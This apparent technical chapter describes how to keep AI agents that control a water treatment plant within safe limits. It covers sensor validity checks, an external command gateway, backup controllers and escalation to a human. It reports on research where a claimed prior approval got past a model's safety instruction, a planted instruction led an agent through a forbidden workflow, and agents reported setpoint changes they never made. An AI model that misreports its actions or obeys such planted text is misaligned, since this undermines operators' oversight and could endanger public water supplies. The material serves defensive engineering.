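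A looser limit can lead to a much worse result. DWQR's *Incident Summary Glassford Service Reservoir Chlorine overdose* describes an event in October 2018 in which an unexplained scaling error sent a reading of zero to the dosing controller, although the chlorine sensor correctly measured 0.7 mg/L. The controller ran the pumps, which were too large for the site, at the maximum staff had set, 90% of capacity. An operator visited, found the signal lost and asked for further alarms to be suppressed, but did not notice the higher dosing. The overdose lasted about 18 hours, and Scottish Water, the utility, calculated that chlorine may have reached 3.5 mg/L. The controller was ordinary automation, but an AI agent with the same reading and pump limit could have done the same.

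A false reading can also look normal. If the analyser freezes at 1.0 mg/L while the true residual falls, the agent has no reason to send a command.

The envelope should therefore state what makes a reading good enough to act on. These are possible conditions for the outlet analyser:

| Condition | Test | A fault that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh reading | A new value in the last two minutes, and some variation over the last 30 | An analyser that goes on measuring stale water |
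| Plausible change | No more than 0.1 mg/L in five minutes | A line that blocks slowly |
| Second sensor | Two analysers agree within 0.2 mg/L | Both analysers share the blocked line |
| Mass balance | Dose minus residual is between 0.7 and 1.1 mg/L | A pump that delivers less than the recorded dose while the analyser reads high |

A fall of 0.6 mg/L in five minutes almost certainly indicates a fault, since mixing in the tank would spread the fall over more than an hour even if dosing stopped completely. The mass balance has to use the dose from about 144 minutes earlier, because the water now at the outlet received its chlorine then. The limits for the mass balance are the consumption range of 0.8 to 1.0 mg/L, widened by 0.1 mg/L at each end for analyser error.

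A single analyser can't distinguish a blocked sample line from a storm, because in both cases the residual appears to fall and the calculated consumption appears to rise. Only a storm requires a higher dose. A second analyser on its own sample line can help tell the two apart.

The mass balance is a more decisive check for the reservoir. If 200 m³ an hour more flows in than out, the level must rise by 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25 m an hour. After 24 minutes, a level sensor that shows no rise is off by more than its normal error of 0.1 m. The comparison should cover hours rather than days, because a flow meter that is wrong by 2% would produce a false difference of 0.25 m in a day.

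The Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri overflowed in December 2005 after this kind of error. It belonged to a pumped-storage power station, which pumped water uphill to generate electricity later. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) compares the reservoir's level sensors with a pressure gauge in the power plant. The day before the failure, the sensors read 4.2 feet (1.3 m) lower than the gauge, both just after the reservoir filled and an hour and a half later. The operators stopped the last pump when the sensors were close to the intended reading, but water was already flowing over the wall. The dam breached, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

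Staff had known since October that the pipe holding the sensors had moved and that the readings were too low. They lowered the pump shutdown levels by 2 feet, less than half the eventual error. The control system averaged the sensors' readings, but averaging couldn't correct for a displacement that affected all of them. The gauge in the power plant would have been an independent check, but only when the pumps were idle, because moving water distorted its reading.

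When a reading fails a validity condition, the software should suspend the agent's authority to write to any tag that depends on that reading. If the chlorine reading is bad, the agent could not change the dose or the contact tank level, but it could still manage the reservoir within its existing flow limits. The dose should return to its last value before the reading became doubtful, since the agent may have acted on the faulty reading for hours before anyone detected the problem. The system should also call an operator, because a low reading may turn out to be correct, in which case the old dose is too low.

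### More rules, more refusals

Every added condition can block a good command. If an envelope has ten conditions and each independently fails when it shouldn't 1% of the time, the agent loses its authority almost 10% of the time. The example plant's water normally consumes 1.0 mg/L of chlorine, which is at the edge of the assumed range. Without the added tolerance, an analyser that read just 0.05 mg/L low would suspend the agent during normal operation.

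Rules can also conflict. To lower the level in the contact tank, an agent would first have to raise the dose, perhaps from 2.0 to 2.4 mg/L. That takes four steps, and the cumulative limit allows three a day. Both rules are sensible, but together they prevent the agent from lowering the level until the next day.

People who get tired of false trips switch protections off. DWQR reports that staff at the Herricks works in Scotland inhibited an automatic shutdown to avoid alarms from a pump that dosed erratically. The other dosing line then failed at 2:45 one morning, and the works kept running. DWQR also reports that when a chlorine drum ran empty at Blairlinnans in September 2024, a low-chlorine shutdown was still inhibited four days after planned work, and undisinfected water entered the supply.

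More layers of protection don't help if nobody maintains them. DWQR's *Incident Summary Alligin WTW Loss of disinfection* describes a works where a chlorine pump ran without delivering any chemical in August 2024. The site had seven controls for this fault, and six did not work effectively. A defective switch registered chlorine flow when there was none. During earlier maintenance, staff had reduced two shutdown limits to 0.01 and 0.05 mg/L and had not reset them. The control centre suppressed an alarm that it should have passed to an operator. Some chlorine remained in the finished water, and later samples passed. DWQR's incident reports cover the occasions when protections failed, so they can't show how often such protections work.

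Requiring two sensors to agree before a shutdown reduces false trips but makes the system more likely to miss a real emergency. If each of two probes fails to respond 1% of the time, independently, a system that shuts down when either probe responds misses one emergency in 10,000, and a system that needs both misses about one in 50. At Taum Sauk, engineers changed the backup system to require both probes instead of either one, and both had to stay wet for 60 seconds. Hendron and colleagues found that the upper probe was 0.7 feet above the lowest point of the wall, so water could spill over before the probe got wet.

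### Choosing which combinations need a rule

An agent with 12 writable tags has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, too many to write a rule for each. The engineer can reduce the number of rules by limiting the result instead of the settings. For example, a single minimum for CT covers residual, volume, flow, temperature and pH, which would otherwise make ten pairs. The engineer can also take tags away from the agent. If lowering the contact tank's level saves little money, removing the level setpoint from the agent's list is safer than maintaining a joint limit for it.

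For the rest, engineers can use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A small team of operators, process engineers and control engineers goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each quantity, such as flow or level. For each deviation this produces, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it. If an agent controls the plant, the team should also ask which of the agent's permitted commands could cause the deviation.

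| Deviation | How it could arise | Result | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less level in the contact tank | Agent saves pumping costs | CT falls to 36 | Minimum CT |
| More flow through the tank | Agent refills the reservoir quickly | CT falls to 48 | Minimum CT |
| No valid chlorine reading | Sample line blocks | Agent overdoses | Suspend dose changes |
| Reverse flow in the raw-water main | Agent stops the works and a non-return valve leaks | Chlorine enters the main | Isolate the chlorine feed before stopping |

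The last row comes from a 2023 incident described in DWQR's *Incident Summary Tomich WTW Disinfection Issue*. A badly seated non-return valve let water drain back towards the borehole whenever the works stopped. The backflow drew chlorine solution from the storage tanks, and the works sent it forward on restarting. Staff first blamed a dosing pump and found the real cause only when the problem happened again a month later. A team that asked about reverse flow might have found the cause earlier, but only if somebody also considered a leaking valve.

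HAZOP usually examines one deviation at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two deviations happen together. A fault tree works backwards from the harm. Siemens Power Generation drew fault trees for Taum Sauk, including one for overfilling the reservoir by pumping, with a branch for level control. For the example plant, a tree might start from "CT below 45" and include the branch "tank level low and residual not raised". The word "and" marks a combination that may need a joint limit.

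The team should prioritize combinations that the agent can produce with its own commands, that could harm people before an operator notices, and that no interlock already prevents. The team can also search for these combinations in a simulator by trying thousands of permitted settings and recording which break a limit. Monsia and colleagues used EPANET, a standard simulator of water networks, to test chlorine strategies over three simulated days in five-minute steps. However, a simulation can reveal only problems that its model includes, and a model with perfect non-return valves would not have shown the problem at Tomich.

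## Enforcing the limits outside the agent

An engineer who has chosen a maximum chlorine dose of 2.4 mg/L still has to decide where to apply that limit. There are five possible places between the agent's instructions and the pump.

| Place | How the limit works there | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions tell the model not to exceed 2.4 | A misreading, a planted instruction, or missing information about the plant |
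| Tool definition | The agent's dose tool accepts only 1.8 to 2.4 | A second tool that can write the same tag, or access to the tool's code |
| Gateway on the write path | A separate program checks each command before forwarding it | Another route to the controller, a false reading, or a mistake in the envelope |
| Controller | The PLC rejects values outside a fixed range | Anyone who can reprogram the PLC |
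| Interlock | Fixed logic or wiring stops the equipment | A failed sensor, or a bypass that staff forgot to remove |

### Prompts and tool definitions

A model may ignore an instruction in its prompt, or lack the information it needs to follow it. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested language models on commands whose safety depends on the condition of a machine. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable while the light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear, but not when somebody has interrupted it. They wrote 15 pairs of cases. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers.

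A model that receives only the text of the command has the same input in the safe state and the unsafe state. If it allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe one. On average, it gets q + (1 − q) = 1 of the two answers right, however capable it is.

None of the four models could reliably tell the paired cases apart without the machine's readings, even when the prompt included the safety rules. With the readings, they solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. All four were small open-weight models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably use the readings better. An ordinary program that applied the rules to the readings solved all 15 pairs, but the same rules had defined the correct answers.

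Safety instructions do help. The researchers also had the smallest model translate requests into machine commands, with and without an instruction to refuse unsafe ones. The model proposed an action for 30 of 35 out-of-range requests without the instruction, and for 7 with it. But when ten requests claimed that somebody had already approved the action, the model proposed an action for all ten, with or without the instruction. At a waterworks, a message saying that the shift manager has approved 3.0 mg/L might get past such an instruction in the same way.

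General-purpose safety filters, which scan text for harmful content, don't reliably enforce the limits. Taukoor and colleagues tried two on 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of them. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers labelled harmless. Neither filter received readings from the machine.

Limits in a tool definition are stronger than limits in a prompt because ordinary software can reject a bad value before it takes effect. The dose tool might accept only numbers from 1.8 to 2.4, or only let the agent raise the dose by 0.1, hold it, or lower it by 0.1. This protection fails if the agent also has a general tool for writing tags or running scripts. Developers also change tools often, and someone adding a feature may not know that a number in the code is a safety limit.

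Checks are harder for an agent to bypass when they run in the server that carries out its commands. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent for a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for experiments. Before any motor moves, the server checks the limit switches, the permitted positions, the speed and the duration of continuous movement, and it applies a separate guard to moves of more than half the motor's range. The researchers tested these checks with four models from three companies to confirm that the checks work regardless of which model issues the command. A waterworks that keeps its limits outside the model can likewise change models without rewriting the limits, although a new model may run into them more often.

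### Controllers and interlocks

Limits enforced by the PLC and the interlocks apply to human operators and agents alike. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* describes a laboratory where the agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels. The agent has no safety logic of its own. The researchers haven't tested the arrangement against deliberate attempts to break it.

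Because the PLC's limits apply to everyone, they have to be wide. An operator may need to set a dose of 3.0 mg/L after a storm, so the PLC in the example plant might accept anything from 1.0 to 4.0 mg/L. It would still reject a dose of 0.2 mg/L, whoever entered it. The narrower range of 1.8 to 2.4 mg/L applies only to the agent, so it belongs in the gateway.

### The gateway's algorithm

The gateway is a small program on its own computer. It holds the credentials for writing to the controllers, and the agent doesn't. The network also blocks direct connections from the agent's computer to the controllers, because the gateway is useless if the agent can go around it. For each command, the gateway takes these steps in order:

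1. Check the sender's identity, and that its envelope is in force and the plant isn't in fallback.
2. Look for the tag, by its exact name, on the envelope's list.
3. Read the current state of the plant, then check the value against its range, any joint limits and the conditions of validity.
4. Check whether a person has recently changed this setpoint or a related one.
5. Check the step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the waiting time.
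6. Write the value to the controller.
7. Read the setpoint back and compare it with the value written.
8. Log the command, the readings and the result.

If a command fails any of the first five steps, the gateway skips the write, logs the refusal and returns the reason to the agent. It also sends some refusals to a person, under the envelope's escalation rule. The gateway checks identity first because every later check depends on which agent sent the command.

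Suppose the dose in the example plant is 2.0 mg/L and the agent requests 2.1. The agent last changed the dose five hours ago, and no person has changed it since yesterday. The water consumes 0.95 mg/L of chlorine, which is within the assumed range. The gateway writes 2.1 and reads back 2.1. An hour later the agent requests 2.2, and the gateway refuses at step 5 because the four-hour wait isn't over. If the gateway reads back 2.0 after writing 2.1, something else has overridden the command, and the gateway should stop the agent from writing to that tag until somebody finds out why.

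The recent-action check matters because an operator may lower the dose without telling the agent, perhaps after a delivery of unusually strong chlorine. The gateway might then block the agent from changing that setpoint for four hours, to give the effect time to appear at the outlet.

The gateway has to read the plant's state itself, because the agent's readings may be out of date. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language-model system controlling two small laboratory heaters took 34 seconds on average to reach a decision, and up to 73 seconds. The heaters kept running on the previous command while it decided, so the temperatures no longer matched those in the prompt. The readings can also change between the gateway's check and its write, so that interval should be as short as possible.

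The gateway should process one command at a time. Otherwise two commands that arrive together could both be checked against the same 0.1 mg/L left in the daily allowance, and both would pass. It should also log each command before writing it to the PLC, so that a crash can't leave an unexplained change. If a sensor or the record of past changes doesn't respond, the gateway can't complete its checks and should refuse the command. If the gateway crashes, the PLC will keep holding the last setpoint, so the trigger for the plant's fallback has to run outside the gateway.

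### Refusing or trimming

Besides refusing an unsafe command, software can change it or prevent the agent from choosing it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three methods. Action projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Action replacement substitutes a safe action for the unsafe one. Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

Trimming is attractive when the agent is right about the direction but wrong about the amount. Suppose the residual is falling and the agent asks to raise the dose from 2.0 to 2.3 mg/L, but the largest permitted step is 0.1 mg/L. Trimming would raise the dose to 2.1 mg/L immediately, while refusal would leave it at 2.0 unless the agent tried again with a smaller step.

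But trimming can mislead the agent. If nobody tells it about the change, it expects the residual to rise by 0.3 mg/L. When the residual rises by only 0.1 mg/L, the agent concludes that the water is consuming 0.2 mg/L more chlorine than before, and it requests another increase.

Trimming can also spoil a safe combination of settings. Suppose the agent wants to run the contact tank half full at a dose of 2.6 mg/L, which would leave a residual of 1.6 mg/L. Trimming the dose to 2.4 mg/L would leave 1.4 mg/L, just below the 1.42 mg/L that the half-full tank needs to disinfect the water with the required margin. Trimming would also hide a gross error, such as 0.2 instead of 2.0.

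The gateway can get most of the benefit by refusing the command and returning the nearest value it would accept. The agent can then request 2.1 a few seconds later, and the delay makes no difference in a tank where water takes more than an hour to reach the outlet. The log contains both commands, so an engineer can see how often the agent requests a value above the limit.

Trimming makes more sense for fast movements. If the agent requests a higher pump speed, the PLC can ramp the pump up gradually to avoid a pressure surge, and the pump still reaches the requested speed. In Rosenthal's simulated distillation column, targets similarly pass through a rate limiter before reaching the controls.

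### Live runs on a Korean air-handling plant

Joo and Kim put a gateway of this kind between language-model agents and working equipment. Their plant dries the air for a test chamber to a frost point near −40 °C. It consists mainly of commercial machines controlled by a PLC, and several research groups use it every day. In each run, the agents could change one setpoint, and nothing else changed any setpoint.

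| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, within a band from 0.3 to 0.9 °C |
| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, 3 to 7% | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 | 4 |
| Time to reach it | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

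The two runs that missed the band both started on weekdays, after other users' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium temperature. In one, the agent issued no command for about three hours. The other was the run that ended after 41 minutes because of five consecutive refusals. Neither run shows whether the target was reachable.

The gateway refused 25 of the 61 commands in the 14 runs. It refused 15 for naming a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine for exceeding the cumulative limit and one for exceeding the step limit.

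The number of refusals doesn't measure how often the agents disobeyed, because they didn't know their limits. One night an agent asked to change the drying rotor, was refused, and ten seconds later raised the humidity setpoint, which it was allowed to change. Agents that know their limits might cause far fewer refusals, but the experiment didn't test any such agents.

The agents' accounts were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. Joo and Kim also had two AI models judge what share of each agent's factual claims had support in the evidence from the same turn. For GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run had no support. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which took readings from the plant on every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, but the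 other judge's figures for each run were very close to its own.

In two of the GLM-5.2 runs, the researchers included the current readings in every prompt and asked again when the agent answered without using a tool. The unsupported share in these runs was 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these measures, although the two runs were also shorter. A waterworks can reduce false reports this way, but a supervisor who wants to know the overnight dose should check the gateway's log, not the agent's summary.

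The experiment can't show how much harm the gateway prevented, because no agent ran without it. Nobody tried to trick the agents or get around the gateway. No person changed a setpoint during a run, so the check for recent human action never had to refuse anything.

### Does a gateway only repeat the controller's limits?

A control engineer might object that the PLC already has limits and that a gateway only adds another computer that can fail. The Korean results partly support this, because ten of the 25 refusals came from rules on step size and cumulative change, which were taken from a guard that the plant's own software already applied to automated setpoint changes.

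The other 15 refusals came from the list of setpoints for each run. The commands were for real setpoints that the plant allows its users to change, so the controller would have had no basis for rejecting them. Joo and Kim conclude that on industrial equipment such commands would reach the controller unless something independent of the agent refused them.

A typical PLC can't enforce the whole envelope. It can't identify who sent a command, so it can't allow 3.0 mg/L from an operator and refuse it from the agent. It also usually has no record of the past 24 hours of changes and no expiry date for the agent's permission. An engineer could add these features, and for one agent with two tags that might be simpler than running a gateway. But each new rule would then require editing the program that runs the plant, with the PLC's key switch out of the "Run" position.

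A second set of limits does need maintenance. Suppose an engineer lowers the maximum dose in the PLC to 2.2 mg/L after a pump change but forgets to update the gateway. The gateway would then approve a dose of 2.3 mg/L, and the PLC would reject it. The read-back in step 7 would reveal the mismatch, but only when the agent tried such a dose. A nightly comparison of the two sets of limits would find it sooner.

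### Checking the predicted effect

A command can pass every check and still cause trouble later. Suppose the agent is allowed to switch off the filling pumps and decides to do so for four hours while electricity is expensive. The reservoir is at 3.5 m and falls by 0.52 m an hour at mean demand. It would reach the 2.5 m low-level alarm after 1.9 hours and be at 1.4 m after four.

A predictive check, like the one in Rosenthal's gate, simulates the command's effects from the plant's current state. If the forecast crosses a limit at any point, the gateway rejects the command. Here it would reject the four-hour stop but could allow a one-hour stop, which would leave the level just below 3.0 m.

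The forecast has to run long enough for the effect to appear. Rosenthal's 30-minute forecast caught many harmful proposals for his simulated column, but it would be too short for chlorine in the example plant, where water takes more than an hour to reach the outlet. The check there would need to cover at least four hours, and errors in the predicted demand and chlorine consumption grow over that time.

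Rosenthal also found a failure that forecasting one command at a time can't detect. After a disturbance, his agent sometimes adopted the column's drifting condition as its new target. The gate accepted each new target because it was safe for the next 30 minutes, and the column drifted further. The gate blocked proposals only once the forecast reached a limit. At two operating points, this blocking reduced the worst accumulated error, the study's measure of deviation over time, from 11.5 to 0.8 and from 9.5 to 0.6.

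But the gate didn't bring the column back. When it blocked a proposal, it substituted the last target it had accepted, which had also drifted by then. In one case it blocked the agent's attempt to return to the proper target because the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow. A gateway at a waterworks would do better to fall back on the last setpoint a person approved.

A one-line clarification in the prompt stopped the drift at its source, reducing it from six of ten runs to none of ten. The prompt therefore affects how well an agent works, but the plant shouldn't rely on it for safety.

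### Recovery from faults

In two studies from Imperial College London, language models proposed recovery plans and a simulation checked them. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) simulated a chemical reactor and a unit that mixes liquids from several tanks. When the system detected a fault, a language model chose a recovery plan and the commands to carry it out. A digital twin, a simulation linked to the plant's data, tested the commands. Fixed rules then checked the result against interlocks and operating limits. The language model could revise a rejected plan a limited number of times before a conventional fallback took over.

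GPT-4.1-mini recovered the mixing unit in all ten runs for each of five faults, and the reactor in 28 of 30 runs. The older GPT-4o-mini recovered the reactor in 23 of 30 runs. It succeeded in only four of the ten runs in which the reactor's cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, mostly because it used up its allowed revisions. The researchers counted runs that exhausted the revisions as failures even if the fallback kept the reactor running, so these figures measure the models' skill, not the safety of the whole system.

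GPT-4o-mini also switched on equipment it should have left alone. In the runs with a worn pump, it activated everything the recovery plan required, but 71 of its 184 activations weren't part of the plan. A gateway could easily stop most of these errors if its tag list changed with the approved plan.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues acknowledge that a digital twin can check a plan only against faults that somebody has modelled, and that their approach is too slow for processes that need a response in milliseconds. A full recovery took half a minute to a minute. At a waterworks, that would be fast enough for managing a reservoir but not for responding to a pressure surge.

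The forecast shouldn't come from the language model. In the earlier heater study, Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's temperature predictions with the correct solution of the heat equations. After 30 seconds, the model's prediction was 3.3 °C too high. In some cases the model left out heat losses, and in another it gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter. On the real heaters, the average error was 0.76 °C for a conventional controller and 1.03 °C for GPT-3.5. These models are old, but a simulation is still easier to test than a language model's predictions.

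### Backup controllers and barrier functions

Control engineers dealt with untrusted controllers before language models existed. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller runs the plant while a monitor watches it, and a simple, trusted backup takes over when safety is at risk. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that takes over and performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground.

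*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) contains a compact version of the rule:

u = u_agent if φ(x, u_agent) is in the safe region C, otherwise u = u_backup

Here x is the current state of the plant, u_agent is the command the agent requests, and φ is the predicted state one time step later. Because the prediction covers only one step, C must include only states from which the backup can still keep the plant within its limits.

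Suppose the backup in the example plant is a rule that starts a standby pump, which takes 30 minutes to come into service and can then meet peak demand. At a peak demand of 625 m³ an hour, the reservoir falls by 0.39 m during those 30 minutes. To keep the level above the alarm at 2.5 m, with 0.1 m for sensor error, the backup has to start the pump at 2.99 m. If it waited until 2.5 m, the level would fall to about 2.1 m before the pump came into service.

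The backup controller is the weak point, because it has to work whenever the monitor switches to it. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that the backup is safe and derives the switching rule from that proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs, because some good backup controllers are too complicated to prove safe. At most waterworks, the dosing loop that ran the plant before the agent was installed is a simpler candidate for the backup. Staff know from years of operation how it behaves, though that experience isn't a mathematical proof of safety.

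A control barrier function works more like a brake than a switch. The engineer defines a safety margin h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly near the edge, and at the edge it can't shrink at all.

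For high water in the example reservoir, h could be 4.5 m minus the current level. With α set to 0.5 per hour, the filter gives these limits:

| Level | Margin h | Fastest permitted rise | Largest net inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.50 m an hour | 400 m³ an hour |
| 4.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m an hour | 200 m³ an hour |
| 4.3 m | 0.2 m | 0.10 m an hour | 80 m³ an hour |
| 4.5 m | 0 m | 0 | 0 |

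If the town uses 117 m³ an hour at night and the agent pumps in 417, the net inflow is 300 m³ an hour. The filter permits this at 3.5 m. At 4.0 m it would cut the pumping to 317 m³ an hour, the nearest rate that satisfies the formula. Barrier filters of this kind trim commands. That works here because the agent's goal is to fill the reservoir, and the reduced rate still fills it, only more slowly. The agent should receive the actual pumping rate so that it doesn't misinterpret the slower rise in the water level.

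*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) names two drawbacks of these filters. They can chatter (switch rapidly back and forth), and they must solve an optimisation problem while the system runs. The computing load hardly matters in a plant that changes setpoints every few minutes. Chattering would wear out pumps and valves, so the gateway would still need its waiting times. Both methods also depend on a correct level reading and a good model of the plant.

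### A replay on data from a water treatment test plant

*Neuro-Agentic Control*, published in July 2026, applies a predictive check to data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The researchers added artificial disturbances to one tank's level readings in a 2019 recording. Google's TimesFM, a general forecasting model, predicted the level 24 time steps ahead. If the forecast exceeded 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed three ways to drain the tank.

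The software rejected proposals that broke fixed rules, such as a drain rate above 60 mm per step. It then adjusted the forecast for each remaining proposal:

new level at step t = forecast level + μ · min(t + 1, δ)

Here μ is the drain rate, a negative number, and δ is the number of steps the drain stays open. The software chose the proposal with the lowest predicted peak, or did nothing if none improved on the original forecast.

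The researchers report that the framework prevented breaches in five of 15 trials and selected no invalid action. When they replaced TimesFM with two older kinds of neural network, the framework prevented breaches in four trials with an LSTM and two with a TCN.

| Forecasting model | Trials with a forecast breach | Breaches "prevented" |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

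A breach counted as prevented if the adjusted forecast stayed below 1,000 mm. This meant each forecasting model was judged on its own predictions, so a model that predicted more breaches had more to prevent. The LSTM prevented every breach it forecast, while TimesFM prevented five of eight. It's unclear from these results which did better, because no real tank level was available for comparison.

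No valve opened in the replay either, so it can't test the formula's assumption that the drain removes a fixed depth of water at every step. The researchers acknowledge that the formula leaves out changes in inflow, pressure effects and sensor delay. The formula can also lower the first point of the forecast by at most 60 mm, so if that point is above 1,060 mm, the trial counts as a breach whatever the agent proposes.

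The software chooses the proposal with the lowest peak and sets no lower limit, so it would choose one that emptied the tank over one that brought it just below the threshold. Two of the three disturbances represented faulty sensors. If a sensor reads too high, the tank isn't overflowing, and the right response is to distrust the reading. Two of the five prevented breaches were of this kind, and in a real plant the framework would have drained a tank that was normal.

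The absence of invalid actions is mostly a result of the design, since fixed code removes any proposal outside the permitted rates and durations. It is little evidence about whether valid actions might do harm. The framework intervened in only eight trials. Even if all eight actions were harmless and the trials were independent, the true rate of harm could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The trials weren't independent, because they all came from the same short recording. The counts of prevented breaches, five and four, also differ by only one trial.

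## Escalation to a human, and what happens if nobody answers

A refused command can leave the plant on settings that have become dangerous, so the envelope's escalation rule passes the decision to a named person. The response times below, like all figures for the example plant, are illustrative.

### When to call someone

| Trigger | Example | How the software recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant needs an action outside the envelope | A storm calls for a dose of 2.8 mg/L, and the agent's maximum is 2.4 | Even the best permitted setting leads to a breach in the forecast |
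| A measurement is invalid | The chlorine analyser freezes | A validity condition fails |
| Refusals repeat | The agent asks three times for a tag that isn't on its list | The gateway counts refusals |
| The forecast disagrees with the plant | The reservoir falls when it should be filling | The gap exceeds the sensor's error |
| The situation is unlisted | A farmer reports a diesel spill upstream | The readings match no plant state in the envelope, or somebody reports a problem |

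The agent can resolve most refusals without a person by accepting the nearest value that the gateway offers. Repeated refusals do need a person, because they suggest that the agent has misunderstood its task or that the envelope doesn't fit the situation.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version of this trigger in a programming agent. An automated check blocks risky actions and tells the agent to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. Ending the process is a reasonable default when it only leaves a program half-written, but a water plant keeps pumping after its agent stops, so the plant also needs a fallback.

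*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to the same result. An agent that is not allowed to lower the chlorine dose could ask to raise the flow, which also weakens disinfection. The gateway should count refused requests with the same effect together, even if they name different tags.

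Unlisted situations are the hardest to recognise automatically. An agent can help by asking for advice, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that agents check in more often as tasks become more complex. But operators can't rely on that, because an agent can miss its own failure to act, as Joo and Kim observed. The gateway should be able to call an operator whether or not the agent asks.

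Suppose a main bursts at 2 a.m. The works pumps 417 m³ an hour into the reservoir, the town uses 117 m³ an hour, and another 900 m³ an hour escapes from the broken pipe. The reservoir loses a net 600 m³ an hour:

600 ÷ 800 = 0.75 m an hour

Without the burst, the level would have risen by 300 ÷ 800 = 0.375 m an hour. After eight minutes the forecast and the measured level are 0.15 m apart, which is more than the sensor's error of 0.1 m. A flow meter on the outlet would show the burst sooner, but one meter can be wrong. In this example the software waits for the level to confirm the burst before calling the operator at 2:10.

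### What the message should contain

An operator who has just woken up needs to know what is happening, what the software proposes, which limit is at risk, how much time is left, and what will happen if they don't answer.

| Part | Message at 2:10 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Present state | Reservoir at 3.4 m and falling by 0.75 m an hour. Outflow is 1,017 m³ an hour; 117 is normal at this time. Pressure is low on the east main. |
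| Proposed action | Close the east main's isolation valve by hand. This cuts off about 300 homes and six hydrants. |
| Limit concerned | Minimum reservoir level, 2.0 m |
| Time left | 110 minutes, until 4:00. Leave for the site by 3:05. |
| Default | If nobody answers by 2:30, the gateway starts the standby pump. |

The message states the consequences of the proposed action because the command alone can look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. At a waterworks, a request to lower the water level in the contact tank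 would look as ordinary if the message left out the high flow through the tank.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They divided 80 volunteers into groups of 20, and each volunteer decided on six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
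|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers more information reduced the number of unsafe approvals, and the extra seconds hardly matter when a reservoir takes two hours to drain. The benefit of arranging the facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, reviewers approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with that arrangement than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each display. The volunteers came from social media, and half of all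 requests were unsafe, far more than an operator would normally see.

Poor approval prompts also contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do. Similarly, "Write 2 to P-204 MODE" wouldn't tell an operator at night what the change would do to the plant.

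The gateway should compile the message from its own readings and log, because an agent's account of events can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues' system likewise took its facts from recorded events, never from the agent's description. They warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead reviewers, so each statement should link to its evidence, and the message should show any gaps in that evidence, such as a failed second flow meter.

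### The time rule

An escalation is useful only if there is still time to act on the answer. The software should call while this condition still holds:

time to the limit > notice + diagnosis + action + plant delay

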